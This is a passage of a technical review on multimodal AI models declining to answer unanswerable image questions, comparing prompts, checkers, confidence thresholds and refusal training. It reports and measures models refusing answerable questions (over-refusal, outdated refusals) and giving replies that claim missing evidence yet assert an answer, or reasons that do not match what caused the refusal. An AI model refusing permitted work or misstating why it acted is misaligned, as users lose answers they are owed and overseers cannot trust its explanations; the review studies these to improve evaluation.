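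Two multimodal models then checked the altered questions, and human annotators confirmed 98% of the "unanswerable" labels in a sample. Some labels are still debatable. The contradictory note leaves the correct evidence in place, so a model that ignores the note and answers from the document arguably makes no mistake.

### Permission to decline and the cost of errors

The standard prompt in MM-AQA doesn't mention declining to answer. A second prompt warns that a wrong answer could have extreme consequences, including prison for the person asking, and tells the model to say "I Don't Know" if it is unsure. In a third setup, a checker reviews each answer given under the standard prompt. The table shows the results for the MMMU questions. The trust scores are calculated from the published accuracy and refusal rates.

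| Model and setup | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 60.7% | 1.2% | −34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, consequences | 59.7% | 41.7% | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checker | 38.2% | 82.9% | 6 |
| GPT-5, standard | 68.3% | 4.9% | −23 |
| GPT-5, consequences | 61.8% | 37.2% | −10 |
| GPT-5, checker | 53.6% | 61.7% | −2 |
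| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, standard | 50.0% | 4.0% | −44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, consequences | 47.3% | 18.2% | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, checker | 36.0% | 56.2% | −20 |

The warning made Claude decline 40 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy fell by only one point. GPT-5 improved less and lost more accuracy. On the document questions, the warning raised the share of unanswerable questions that Claude declined from 17.0% to 71.2%, and GPT-5's share from 2.0% to 53.5%, while accuracy fell by less than three points for both. Even so, only Claude with a checker scores above 0 in the table. A model that refused everything would score 0, and a perfect model would score 54.

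The warning both permits abstention and adds stakes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Research on text-only models suggests that permission matters more. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one study in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models barely changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores became strongly negative when penalties were high.

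A cleaner test would compare two prompts that differ only in whether they permit the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does this for text questions. One prompt asks only for an answer, and the other also tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

Developers can also state the penalty for an error as a required level of confidence. When *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets this level at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, equivalent to an error penalty λ of about 5.7. Stating the rule gives the model an incentive to be careful, but no information about how likely it is to be right.

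### Looking for the evidence first

A calmer instruction worked better for Claude on the MMMU questions. The instruction was to work out what evidence was present and what was missing, and then decide whether to answer. Claude declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both higher than under the standard prompt. The paper's other figures imply that it refused about 40 of the 300 answerable questions, which gives a trust score of about 6, the same as with the checker.

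On the document questions, the same instruction lowered Claude's accuracy from 67.3% to 46.4%, while Claude declined 82.8% of the unanswerable ones. The dramatic warning lowered accuracy much less on these questions. A developer therefore has to test each instruction on the kind of question users will ask, and count how many correct answers are lost.

### Thresholds on confidence

A model can also rate its confidence in each answer, and the developer can treat low-rated answers as refusals. *Knowing When Not to Answer* had Claude rate its answers from 1 to 5 and tried every cutoff. Each cell below gives the share of answerable questions Claude got right, then the share of unanswerable ones it declined.

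| Ratings treated as refusals | MMMU questions | Document questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7%, 5.5% | 66.8%, 26.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 59.3%, 14.2% | 66.7%, 42.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 57.7%, 26.5% | 65.7%, 52.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 47.7%, 58.9% | 60.1%, 76.6% |

The ratings were useful for documents. Accepting only answers rated 5 gave a trust score of about 11, close to the checker's 12, and kept far more correct answers (60.1% against 46.2%). On the MMMU questions, Claude gave high ratings whether or not a question was answerable, so the strictest cutoff lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with the loosest.

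The best cutoff depends on which score is used. The paper ranks cutoffs by a correlation measure, which favours the loosest one for MMMU, but the trust score rises from about −32 with the loosest cutoff to −3 with the strictest. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers compared the cutoffs on the test questions themselves.

Confidence computed from the model's own probabilities did worse. The researchers could test this only on Qwen2.5-VL, because these probabilities aren't available for the other two models. Qwen's probabilities ranked its answers hardly better than chance, and the best cutoff by the paper's measure made it refuse every question. When Claude instead estimated the probability that its answer was correct, it declined 84.9% of the unanswerable MMMU questions at the best cutoff, but answered only 29.3% of the answerable ones correctly.

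A confidence threshold can't catch mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identified wrong answers with above-median probability among the answers least sensitive to the image. Of the models it tested, LLaVA-NeXT had the largest share of these wrong answers on one benchmark of misleading figures, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B had the smallest.

Stated ratings have a different weakness. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the written perception and reasoning that precede Qwen3-VL-8B's rating. In about 64–73% of cases, the model's confidence in its perception hardly changed. The share was higher, at 70–79%, in a version trained to give better-calibrated ratings. A rating that stays the same when the written perception changes is a poor guide to whether the model saw the suitcase tags.

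### Agreement among samples

MM-AQA also tests a longer version of the agreement test that Kalai and colleagues used with GPT-5. Claude answered each question ten times, and the system declined unless more than half of the answers matched. On MMMU, it declined only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions, and accuracy fell to 49.0%. On documents, it declined 69.2% of the unanswerable questions, but accuracy was only 41.4%.

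*From Knowing to Abstaining* tested a more refined version that groups ten replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread. This method classified questions as answerable or unanswerable with 68–69% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, where chance is 50%, but only 52–53% on two others. Generating ten replies takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, so the method would need a clear advantage over a simple instruction to be worth using, and it showed no such advantage in these tests.

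### A second model as checker

In the checker setup, the model answers and then a second copy of it reviews the question, the picture and the answer. The checker either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". Its prompt includes instructions to look for flaws and to treat approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining, so some of its caution comes from the prompt.

With the checker, Claude's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. The published rates imply that the checker refused about half of these questions and cut wrong answers from about 39% to 12%, so it removed more wrong answers than correct ones.

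GPT-5's checker was worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones. For every hundred answerable questions, it removed about 15 correct answers and only six wrong ones. By these figures, the checker raises GPT-5's trust score only if more than about 14% of the questions are unanswerable, so a developer whose users nearly always supply a usable picture would do better without it. Allowing up to three rounds of review brought GPT-5's accuracy back up to 59.1%, but GPT-5 then declined only 45.8% of the unanswerable questions.

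### Asking newer models whether a question has an answer

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested several newer but smaller models on 300 questions about ordinary, unedited photographs. Half the questions were unanswerable, usually because the relevant detail was too small or hidden.

Each model first received only the question. In a separate run, it had to say, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

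| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when answering | Unanswerable questions flagged when asked | Answerable questions accepted when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |

GPT-5.4 mini declined only one of the 63 unanswerable counting questions when asked to answer them, but flagged all 63 when asked whether they could be answered. A developer could first ask the model whether each question can be answered, then request answers only to those it judges answerable. This would work well with GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen3.8, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it would block more than 60% of the answerable questions.

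These rates may look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers kept an unanswerable question only if another Qwen model was confident that the image lacked the evidence. This filter removes cases on which models disagree. Still, *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) reports that models tested on synthetic physics videos in *TRAPSBench* (2026) also encoded the need to abstain without expressing it.

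### Whether refusal training is still needed

*Knowing When Not to Answer* argues for refusal training partly because no prompt or checker brought any system above 65% on both accuracy and declining. But accuracy also depends on what a model knows. Claude answered only 60.7% of the answerable MMMU questions correctly under the standard prompt, so even perfect judgment about when to decline would have left its accuracy below 65%. The researchers also trained no models, so they couldn't compare training with prompting.

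The questions that prompting failed to catch support their conclusion better. Telling a model to decline when unsure does little good if it doesn't notice the problem. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 78.5% of the MMMU questions that the researchers had rewritten to make no sense for the picture, but only 26.2% of those whose picture they had masked or cropped. On documents, it declined 86.4% of questions when evidence was missing and 37.6% when a note contradicted the evidence.

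*From Knowing to Abstaining* compares retraining with prompting more directly. Its Rep2Act method trains a model to choose between answering and declining before it writes its reply. The share of correct choices rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, and from 59.3% to 88.7% with 7 billion. Putting the same choice to the untrained models as a yes/no question raised the share to 74.7% and 83.4%. The extra question achieved about three-fifths of Rep2Act's improvement for the smaller model and four-fifths for the larger one.

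Rep2Act's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar questions. On two other benchmarks, the smaller model's rate of correct choices rose from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4% after training.

Training may be more valuable when errors are heavily penalized. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out that Mohamadi and colleagues' text-only models, each trained for a single penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Instructions can also backfire. Models described missing images more often when Asadi and colleagues told them to rely on visual evidence.

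These results don't make refusal training unnecessary, but its benefit should be measured against the same model without that training, given a well-tested instruction and perhaps asked a yes/no question first. Comparing the trained model with one that hasn't been told it may decline exaggerates what training adds.

### Getting a better picture instead

If moving the camera would show what an object is, refusing to identify it may not help the user much. Some models can search the web or zoom in themselves, as o3 did with the mosaic, but often only the user can get a better view. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 multimodal models would ask for one. In the main test, a model could name the object, say it didn't know, or request help such as moving an obstruction, improving the image or adding detail to a sketch. If the request was valid, the model received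 a new image.

The models identified 79.8% of the objects when given a clear image from the start, but their accuracy was more than 60 points lower when they had to ask for one. For objects hidden behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, and GPT-5.2 got none right. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers had removed questions that models could often answer from the first image. Answering "I don't know" counted as a failure.

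Hints made the models ask for help more often, but raised average accuracy by only 8.3 points, to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models kept requesting help until they reached the limit. Some models didn't seem to understand what they were requesting. When De Min and colleagues replaced the valid requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose the irrelevant requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the valid ones.

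Training improved performance more than hints did. GRPO training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a smaller reward for a valid request and 0 for anything else. With a reward of 0.75 for requests, a small Qwen2.5-VL model trained only on sketches and cropped photographs improved from 11.0% to 38.6% across all seven kinds of task. When the reward for a request equalled that for a correct answer, the model made about 15 requests per question and rarely answered.

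## Checking that the model refuses for the right reason

Training can make a model refuse far more often without making it better at identifying which questions it can't answer. A model that declines 95% of unanswerable questions may have detected that the pictures lack the evidence, or it may have learned to decline regardless of what the pictures show. Its refusal rate is the same either way, so an evaluator needs other checks.

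### Replies that refuse and answer at once

The simplest check is to read the whole reply. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues did this on a large scale in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They tested the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 pictures from MoHoBench. They also trained each model on 10,000 other examples with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

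A language model, Qwen3.5, then sorted the replies into four groups:

- attempted answers
- refusals that cite a lack of visual evidence, including a false premise or an unclear question
- refusals that cite safety
- refusals that give no clear reason

It separately flagged mixed replies, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. An invented example is "The image doesn't show why the elephants have gathered, but they are there because of a drought."

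Each cell below gives the share of refusals, then the share of mixed replies, when the prompt contained only the picture and the question.

| Training | InternVL3, 2 billion | InternVL3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9%, 1.8% | 26.6%, 1.6% | 34.7%, 2.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.7%, 27.9% | 90.3%, 17.1% | 94.9%, 17.7% |
| DPO | 40.4%, 2.1% | 31.1%, 1.0% | 88.7%, 24.1% |
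| ORPO | 83.9%, 33.2% | 87.3%, 13.4% | 94.2%, 22.3% |
| SimPO | 20.0%, 2.8% | 27.7%, 1.7% | 38.9%, 2.6% |

Fine-tuning and ORPO raised refusals to 84–95%, but up to a third of the replies also contained an attempted answer. Many of these mixed replies count towards the refusal rate. When prompted to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model refused 897 of the 900 questions (99.7%). However, 277 of its replies were mixed, so at least 274 of the refusals included an attempted answer. Only about 69% of its replies were clean refusals.

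The training still had a large effect when Suresh and colleagues excluded mixed replies. ORPO's increase for the smallest model fell from 70.0 to 64.5 percentage points.

A reply that mixes an answer with doubt can help a user, as in "Probably four, but I'm not sure." The main version of the text-only method in *R-Tuning* (2023) teaches the model to reply this way. But a mixed reply can also say the picture doesn't show something and then state it as fact, which doesn't help the user, so mixed replies need to be counted separately.

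### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

Before training, between 29% and 38% of refusals gave no clear reason. After fine-tuning, almost all cited missing evidence. This may not be progress, because every test question was unanswerable, so "the image doesn't provide enough information" was always a suitable reason. A model could be classed as citing missing evidence just by adding that sentence to every reply. In MoHoBench's own fine-tuning experiment, explanations became much worse as refusals became more frequent.

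A model may also cite missing evidence when something else has made it refuse. Suresh and colleagues instructed the untrained models to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so the instruction should have changed nothing. But when it came before the question, the smaller InternVL3's refusal rate nearly doubled, from 13.9% to 27.1%. Of the 160 new refusals, 10 cited safety, 87 cited missing evidence and 63 gave no clear reason. The instruction may have made the model examine the questions more carefully, but it had much less effect on the other two models.

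Another experiment changed the models' internal activations. The researchers took the average activations for questions a model had refused and subtracted the average for questions it had answered. They then added a fixed amount of this difference, v, while the model processed new questions:

new activation = old activation + α × v / (length of v)

The intervention increased refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Random changes of the same size produced no such increase in the two prompts where the researchers tried them. Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, although the intervention added no information about the picture. The reason a model gives for refusing therefore does not reliably explain what caused the refusal.

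Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety may also share part of their mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this in text-only models with 213 sets of four questions. Each set has one question about something fictional or unsupported and one about something real but sensitive, each paired with a nearly identical question that the model should answer.

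Averaging the difference in activations between the refused questions and their partners gave one direction for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were closest, the angle between them was about 37–46 degrees, while unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. A classifier trained on safety refusals separated knowledge refusals from their answerable partners with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

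This suggests that safety training could change how often a model says it doesn't know, and an evaluator might mistake the change for better self-knowledge. But the evidence is limited, because Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, and because a made-up name may be easier to spot than a real fact the model doesn't know.

### Moving an instruction without changing the evidence

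If a model refuses because the picture lacks evidence, it shouldn't matter much whether an instruction comes before or after the question. Suresh and colleagues tested both positions, again using models without refusal training. When the instruction was to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, the two InternVL3 models refused about eight percentage points less often with the instruction after the question than before it, while Qwen2.5-VL refused 15 points more often.

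Across the three instructions tested, moving the instruction changed whether the model answered or refused for 14–24% of questions. Total refusal rates can hide this. With the safety instruction, the smaller InternVL3's rate fell by only three percentage points, but about 12% of the questions switched from refusal to answer and 9% switched the other way.

Some switching is expected when a model is close to undecided. With the evidence instruction before the question, a random change to the activations switched the model's response on 9–14% of questions, while moving the instruction switched it on 14–24%. Moving the instruction therefore had a moderately larger effect than a random change.

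The experiment doesn't show that refusal-trained models are equally unstable. A model that refuses nearly everything would be very stable on this test, so the test needs to be paired with one on answerable questions.

### Answerable questions that resemble unanswerable ones

Suresh and colleagues asked all 12 trained models to explain what was in each of the 176 pictures, and none of them ever refused. This rules out the simplest failure, in which a model refuses every request.

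Asking a model to describe a picture is a weak test of over-refusal, because any picture can support some description and the request looks nothing like a MoHoBench question. The training examples also seem to come from that benchmark, so the models probably saw few or no questions they should have answered. A model that learned to decline every specific question but describe any picture on request would pass the test.

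The researchers also tested 650 questions from MMMU, where needless refusals would lower accuracy. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 percentage points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. This is better evidence, but over-refusal may depend on the question format, and MMMU usually supplies a list of possible answers, unlike the questions used in training. Wang and colleagues included multiple-choice science questions in their training data, and their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 refused 70% of MMMU questions.

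Some refusals on the test itself may also be over-refusals. Of the 900 questions, 305 are MoHoBench's subjective ones, which don't always call for a refusal. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL attempted only 46 answers in total, so it refused at least 259 of the subjective questions, or 85%, compared with about 6% before training. The benchmark counts this increase as a success.

A stronger test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one about the same picture. For a picture of elephants bathing, the unanswerable question could be "How do the elephants keep warm in the blizzard?" and the answerable one "How do the elephants keep cool in the heat?" The model would earn a point only if it refused the first and answered the second correctly. A model that always refuses would score zero, and one that refuses at random half the time would score at most 25%.

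Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched questions of this kind. Son and colleagues built sets that show how to make such questions for text.

### Comparing refusals with random refusals

An evaluator can also estimate over-refusal from ordinary benchmarks. If the original model answered everything, then roughly

share of refusals that replaced a correct answer ≈ (accuracy before − accuracy after) / refusal rate

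If a model refused at random, the share of its refusals that replaced correct answers would roughly equal its original accuracy. For a model that had been right 60% of the time, about 60% of refusals would be needless. That share should be well below 60% if the model can recognize when it is likely to be wrong.

The table applies this to Wang and colleagues' published results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, which refused none of these questions before training. A-OKVQA tests common sense and general knowledge, and MMBench covers a broad range of perception and reasoning.

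| Benchmark | Expected from random refusals | After fine-tuning | After CA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 79% | 64% | 36% |
| GQA | 60% | 38% | about 0% |
| MMBench | 63% | 42% | 24% |
| MMMU | 35% | 28% | 27% |

Both methods did better than random refusal on every benchmark, so the models had learned something about which questions to decline. CA-DPO chose those questions much better than fine-tuning did on the first three benchmarks. But most of the fine-tuned model's refusals on A-OKVQA replaced correct answers.

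On MMMU, neither method did much better than chance. The original model got only 35% right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses among the options. A model has little basis for predicting which of its guesses will be right.

These are net figures, so if training also corrected some old errors, there were more needless refusals than the formula gives. That probably explains part of the 0% on GQA, where CA-DPO slightly raised accuracy while refusing 13% of the questions. Publishing the result for each question before and after training would avoid the problem.

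### Refusals that follow confidence

Wang and colleagues offer more direct evidence of awareness. They measured confidence by how often the original LLaVA-1.5 had answered a question correctly. Their trained models refused more often as this confidence fell, both on questions like those in the training data and on A-OKVQA, which they hadn't used for training. A model with a fixed habit of refusing wouldn't show this pattern.

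A model's refusals could rise as its average confidence falls just because it has learned which kinds of question are risky. If questions asking for the name of a bird are usually hard for the model, for example, it could refuse all of them, even when it can identify the bird. The result on A-OKVQA makes this shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better check is to test whether, within one type of question, the model names the birds it can identify and refuses to name the others.

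The trained models were also more accurate on the questions they chose to answer, even at the same confidence level. Wang and colleagues infer that awareness of its limits helps a model use its information more effectively. But this gain, though useful, could arise without any better use of information if the model refuses mostly questions it would get wrong. For example, if a model would get six of ten questions right, and it refuses three it would get wrong and one it would get right, it answers five of the remaining six correctly, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 83%.

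### What probes and probabilities can establish

To test whether LLaVA-1.5's internal state reflects why it fails on a question, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training questions that the model almost never answered correctly. For some, the picture lacked the necessary information, and others went beyond what the model knew or could perceive. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the two kinds using the model's final-layer representation of the first token of its reply, and they report high accuracy on 200 other questions.

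So the model's activations contain information that separates the two kinds of question before the model has written a full reply. But the questions beyond the model's ability came from existing datasets, while the unanswerable ones were shuffled pairs or written by GPT-4o. The classifier might partly detect GPT-4o's style or an obvious mismatch of topic. A classifier given only the text of the questions would show how well the wording alone separates the two kinds.

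The probe also doesn't test the distinction that matters most for refusal, between questions the model should decline and questions it should answer, because all 2,000 questions were ones it should decline. Separating those questions by cause also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it refuses. Wang and colleagues note that the refusals don't express the difference between causes, and suggest training models to explain what is missing.

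Song and colleagues compared known and unknown questions by measuring the average log-probability per token of "I don't know" before and after ORPO training. If the refusal has five tokens, their figures mean that training made it about 2.3 times as likely on unknown questions and 1.8 times as likely on known ones. On the same assumption, the refusal was about 1.5 times as likely on unknown questions as on known ones before training, and 1.9 times as likely afterwards.

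That is a real but modest shift in the right direction. The researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the refusal is under the model, but it is calculated from the same log-probabilities and adds no independent support. Averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap. It would be more informative to pick one known and one unknown question at random, many times, and report how often the unknown one has the higher refusal probability. A model with no awareness of what it knows would score 50%.

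### Why refusal training overshoots

Researchers have studied the causes of over-refusal more closely in text-only models. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the usual fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies made models less accurate in their experiments. Accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set drawn from real searches.

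They blame two conflicts in the training data. One, a "static conflict," arises when two questions look almost the same to the model but have opposite targets. Suppose a model counts the tagged suitcases in one photograph correctly seven times out of ten, and those in a similar photograph six times out of ten. With the threshold that Song and colleagues used, the model would be trained to answer the first question and refuse the second, but it may learn to refuse both. Dropping questions with middling accuracy, as Wang and colleagues do for fine-tuning, should reduce such conflicts.

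A "dynamic conflict" arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay the same. To show this, Zhu, Ma and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. They then tested it on other questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where it had previously given the correct option a probability below 0.5. That probability rose for 69% of them. Even a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 would count, so the share the model became able to answer reliably may be much smaller. Still, some refusal labels can become wrong before training ends.

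CRaFT addresses this problem by running the trial fine-tuning first and removing from the refusal examples any question on which the model improved. It then favors the remaining questions on which the model's answers were least certain. The researchers report better overall performance, but favoring uncertain answers would tend to leave out questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

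### Refusals that outlast the model's ignorance

Refusals can also become outdated after training ends. For example, a developer might teach a model to decline to count tagged suitcases because it counts them correctly only one time in ten. Later training in counting might then raise that to nine times in ten.

The model might keep refusing even if the developer doesn't reuse the old refusal examples. Better perception lets the model count correctly, but doesn't necessarily make it less likely to refuse. Needless refusals would be especially hard to notice if the developer measured only errors, because a refusal isn't counted as an error.

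The evidence for this lasting effect is indirect. Zhu, Ma and colleagues measured learning only during fine-tuning, and the harm that Wei and colleagues saw from a fixed record of their model's knowledge also arose during training. However, the DPO results from Song and colleagues suggest that later training can remove refusals quite easily, including justified ones. How long an outdated refusal lasts probably depends on whether later training includes similar questions with answers.

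A developer can test for outdated refusals by collecting the questions a model declines and asking them again several times, requiring an answer. If the model is usually right, it can now answer questions it still refuses. The higher the penalty for errors, the more often the model should be right before the developer relabels those questions as answerable. The test should exclude questions whose pictures lack the evidence needed to answer them, since a correct answer would only be a lucky guess.

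### A checklist for an evaluator

1. Count clean refusals, mixed replies and attempted answers separately, and have people check a sample.
2. Move the instruction, then replace it with an irrelevant one. Count the questions that switch, and compare that with an unchanged repeat run.
3. Pair unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones in the format users will use. Give credit only when the model handles both correctly.
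4. Compare the correct answers lost to refusals with the number that random refusals would lose.
5. Check that refusals rise as the current model's confidence falls within each type of question.
6. Test any internal probe on matched known and unknown questions, and against a classifier that sees only the wording.
7. After every update to the model, require answers to the answerable questions it now refuses, and relabel those it gets right.

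## Comparing the two approaches on one scale

No published test seems to compare refusal training with the standard methods for improving perception. Wang and colleagues compared their refusal training, InBoL, with two simpler alternatives: a prompt that told the model to apologise and decline if it lacked enough information, and ordinary fine-tuning on about 11,000 examples, with correct answers to answerable questions and refusals for unanswerable ones. They did not test RLHF-V or RLAIF-V.

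Ordinary fine-tuning is a weak substitute for those methods. It changed the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's accuracy by between −4.2 and +0.5 percentage points on the four main benchmarks, and anyone who defends better perception would expect larger gains.

Papers on perception leave the opposite gap. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) compares several methods, including RLAIF-V, on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, but uses hallucination benchmarks and general tests of ability. Song and colleagues note that preference training for multimodal models has focused on the quality of answers, while their own work targets the choice between answering and refusing. Zhu and colleagues compare four training methods for MoHoBench, but use all four to teach honesty. Any comparison therefore has to be made indirectly, by converting refusals and correct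 answers into the same units.

### What InBoL gained and gave up

The table gives trust scores, out of 100, for the smaller LLaVA-1.5. "Refusal fine-tuning" is InBoL's first method, which trains the model on examples that pair unknown questions with refusals. CA-DPO is InBoL's confidence-weighted preference training.

| Version | A-OKVQA | GQA | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 19.3 | −30.6 | 25.6 |
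| Refusal prompt | 39.7 | 20.7 | −22.7 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.1 | 21.6 | −29.9 | 26.9 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 47.2 | 24.8 | 0.1 | 31.9 |
| CA-DPO | 62.1 | 33.8 | −4.0 | 35.0 |

CA-DPO scored higher than the original model on all four benchmarks. Refusal fine-tuning scored lower than the original model on A-OKVQA, where the original already answered 78.6% of questions correctly. It reduced correct answers there by 23.1 points and errors by only 13.2, so it improves the score only if the penalty for an error is more than 23.1/13.2, or about 1.75, times the credit for a correct answer. CA-DPO reduced correct answers by 6.3 points and errors by 11.3, so its break-even penalty is about 0.56.

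| Benchmark | Refusal fine-tuning: correct answers lost, errors removed, break-even λ | CA-DPO: the same |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 23.1, 13.2, 1.75 | 6.3, 11.3, 0.56 |
| GQA | 9.2, 14.7, 0.63 | none, 13.7, 0 |
| MMMU | 19.5, 50.2, 0.39 | 15.0, 41.6, 0.36 |
| MMBench | 16.4, 22.7, 0.72 | 4.4, 13.8, 0.32 |

A model that refused every MMMU question would score 0, which is higher than CA-DPO's score and only 0.1 below refusal fine-tuning's. If the penalty for an error is slightly larger than the reward for a correct answer, refusing everything beats both trained versions, despite their good break-even figures. So on this benchmark, refusal training mostly reduced the harm from a weak model's wrong answers.

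On A-OKVQA, CA-DPO scores higher than both the original model and refusing everything when the penalty is between about 0.56 and 7.1. Refusal fine-tuning is never the best choice on this dataset, because it scores lower than CA-DPO until the penalty reaches about 9, and by then refusing everything scores higher than either.

Differences of a few points are weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-72B instead of GPT-4o to write the unanswerable training questions, CA-DPO's scores changed by 1.8 to 3.4 points. The gains on GQA and MMMU are much larger, but the gain on A-OKVQA is only 5 points.

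### A table with the wrong headings

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions like those in the training data. The column headings in that table seem to be wrong. For the original model, it lists an accuracy of 12.0%, a refusal rate of 46.1% and a trust score of −6.5, but the formula would give

2 × 12.0 + 46.1 − 100 = −29.9

If 46.1% is the accuracy, a trust score of −6.5 implies a refusal rate of 1.3%. On the same reading, CA-DPO has an accuracy of 49.1% and a refusal rate of 30.3%, and another table in the paper reports the same figures. The column headed "accuracy" probably contains the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions, which rose from 12% to 87% with CA-DPO.

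In the table, ordinary fine-tuning and CA-DPO both got 49.1% of the questions right, but CA-DPO gave about half as many wrong answers (20.6% against 40.2%). However, the researchers had picked the questions so that the original model would get about half of them right. At that level, even a slight ability to spot errors makes refusing worthwhile when λ is 1. A stronger model would need to choose its refusals more carefully.

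### Converting refusals into accuracy

A developer deciding between the two approaches could ask how accurate a model would have to be, without ever refusing, to match one that refuses. A model that never refuses and has accuracy a scores a − λ(1 − a). Setting this equal to the score of the refusing model and solving for a gives

equivalent accuracy = Acc + RefR × λ/(1 + λ)

The trust score sets λ to 1, so replacing an error with a refusal raises the score half as much as replacing it with a correct answer. The fraction rises to three-quarters when λ is 3 and nine-tenths when λ is 9. As errors are penalized more heavily, it matters less whether a developer replaces them with correct answers or refusals.

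The table applies this to whichever of InBoL's two trained versions scores higher.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Accuracy needed to match at λ = 1 | Accuracy needed to match at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 78.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| GQA | 59.7% | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| MMMU | 34.7% | 50.1% | 67.5% |
| MMBench | 62.8% | 67.5% | 75.7% |

At λ = 1, better perception or reasoning would need to add only 2.5 percentage points on A-OKVQA to match refusal training, but 15.4 on MMMU. At λ = 3, a model that refuses everything scores the same as one with 75% accuracy, so it beats both trained versions on GQA and MMMU and almost equals the better one on MMBench.

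*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on perception first and then reasoning, which raised its average score on visual mathematics from 45.2% to 51.1%. If the model never refuses, this 5.9-point gain adds 11.8 points to its trust score, more than CA-DPO added on A-OKVQA or MMBench. The test and model differ from those used for CA-DPO, so the result shows only that better training can produce gains of the required size.

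However, a large gain doesn't make a model trustworthy if the model started from a low level. Even after this training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged only 51.1% on visual mathematics, so its trust score would be about 2 if it answered every question.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

On MMMU, newer models have scored well above the 50.1% that LLaVA-1.5 would have needed. *DRVEXO-4B-Unified* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters got 668 of the 900 validation questions right, or 74.2%. It also lists the developers' own scores for InternVL3.5-4B (66.6%) and Gemma 3 4B (48.8%). All three are smaller than the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5.

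Even if the 4-billion-parameter model never refused, its 74.2% accuracy would give it a trust score of 48.4, compared with 0.1 for the better of the refusal-trained LLaVA-1.5 models. After LLaVA-1.5's poor MMMU results in 2023, a developer would have gained far more by waiting for a better model than by teaching LLaVA-1.5 to refuse.

Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), a leaderboard for the harder version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. But if all its other replies are errors, a penalty of 9 per error reduces the model's score to about 6 points out of 100, barely above the zero it would get for refusing everything. A penalty of 10 would put it slightly below zero.

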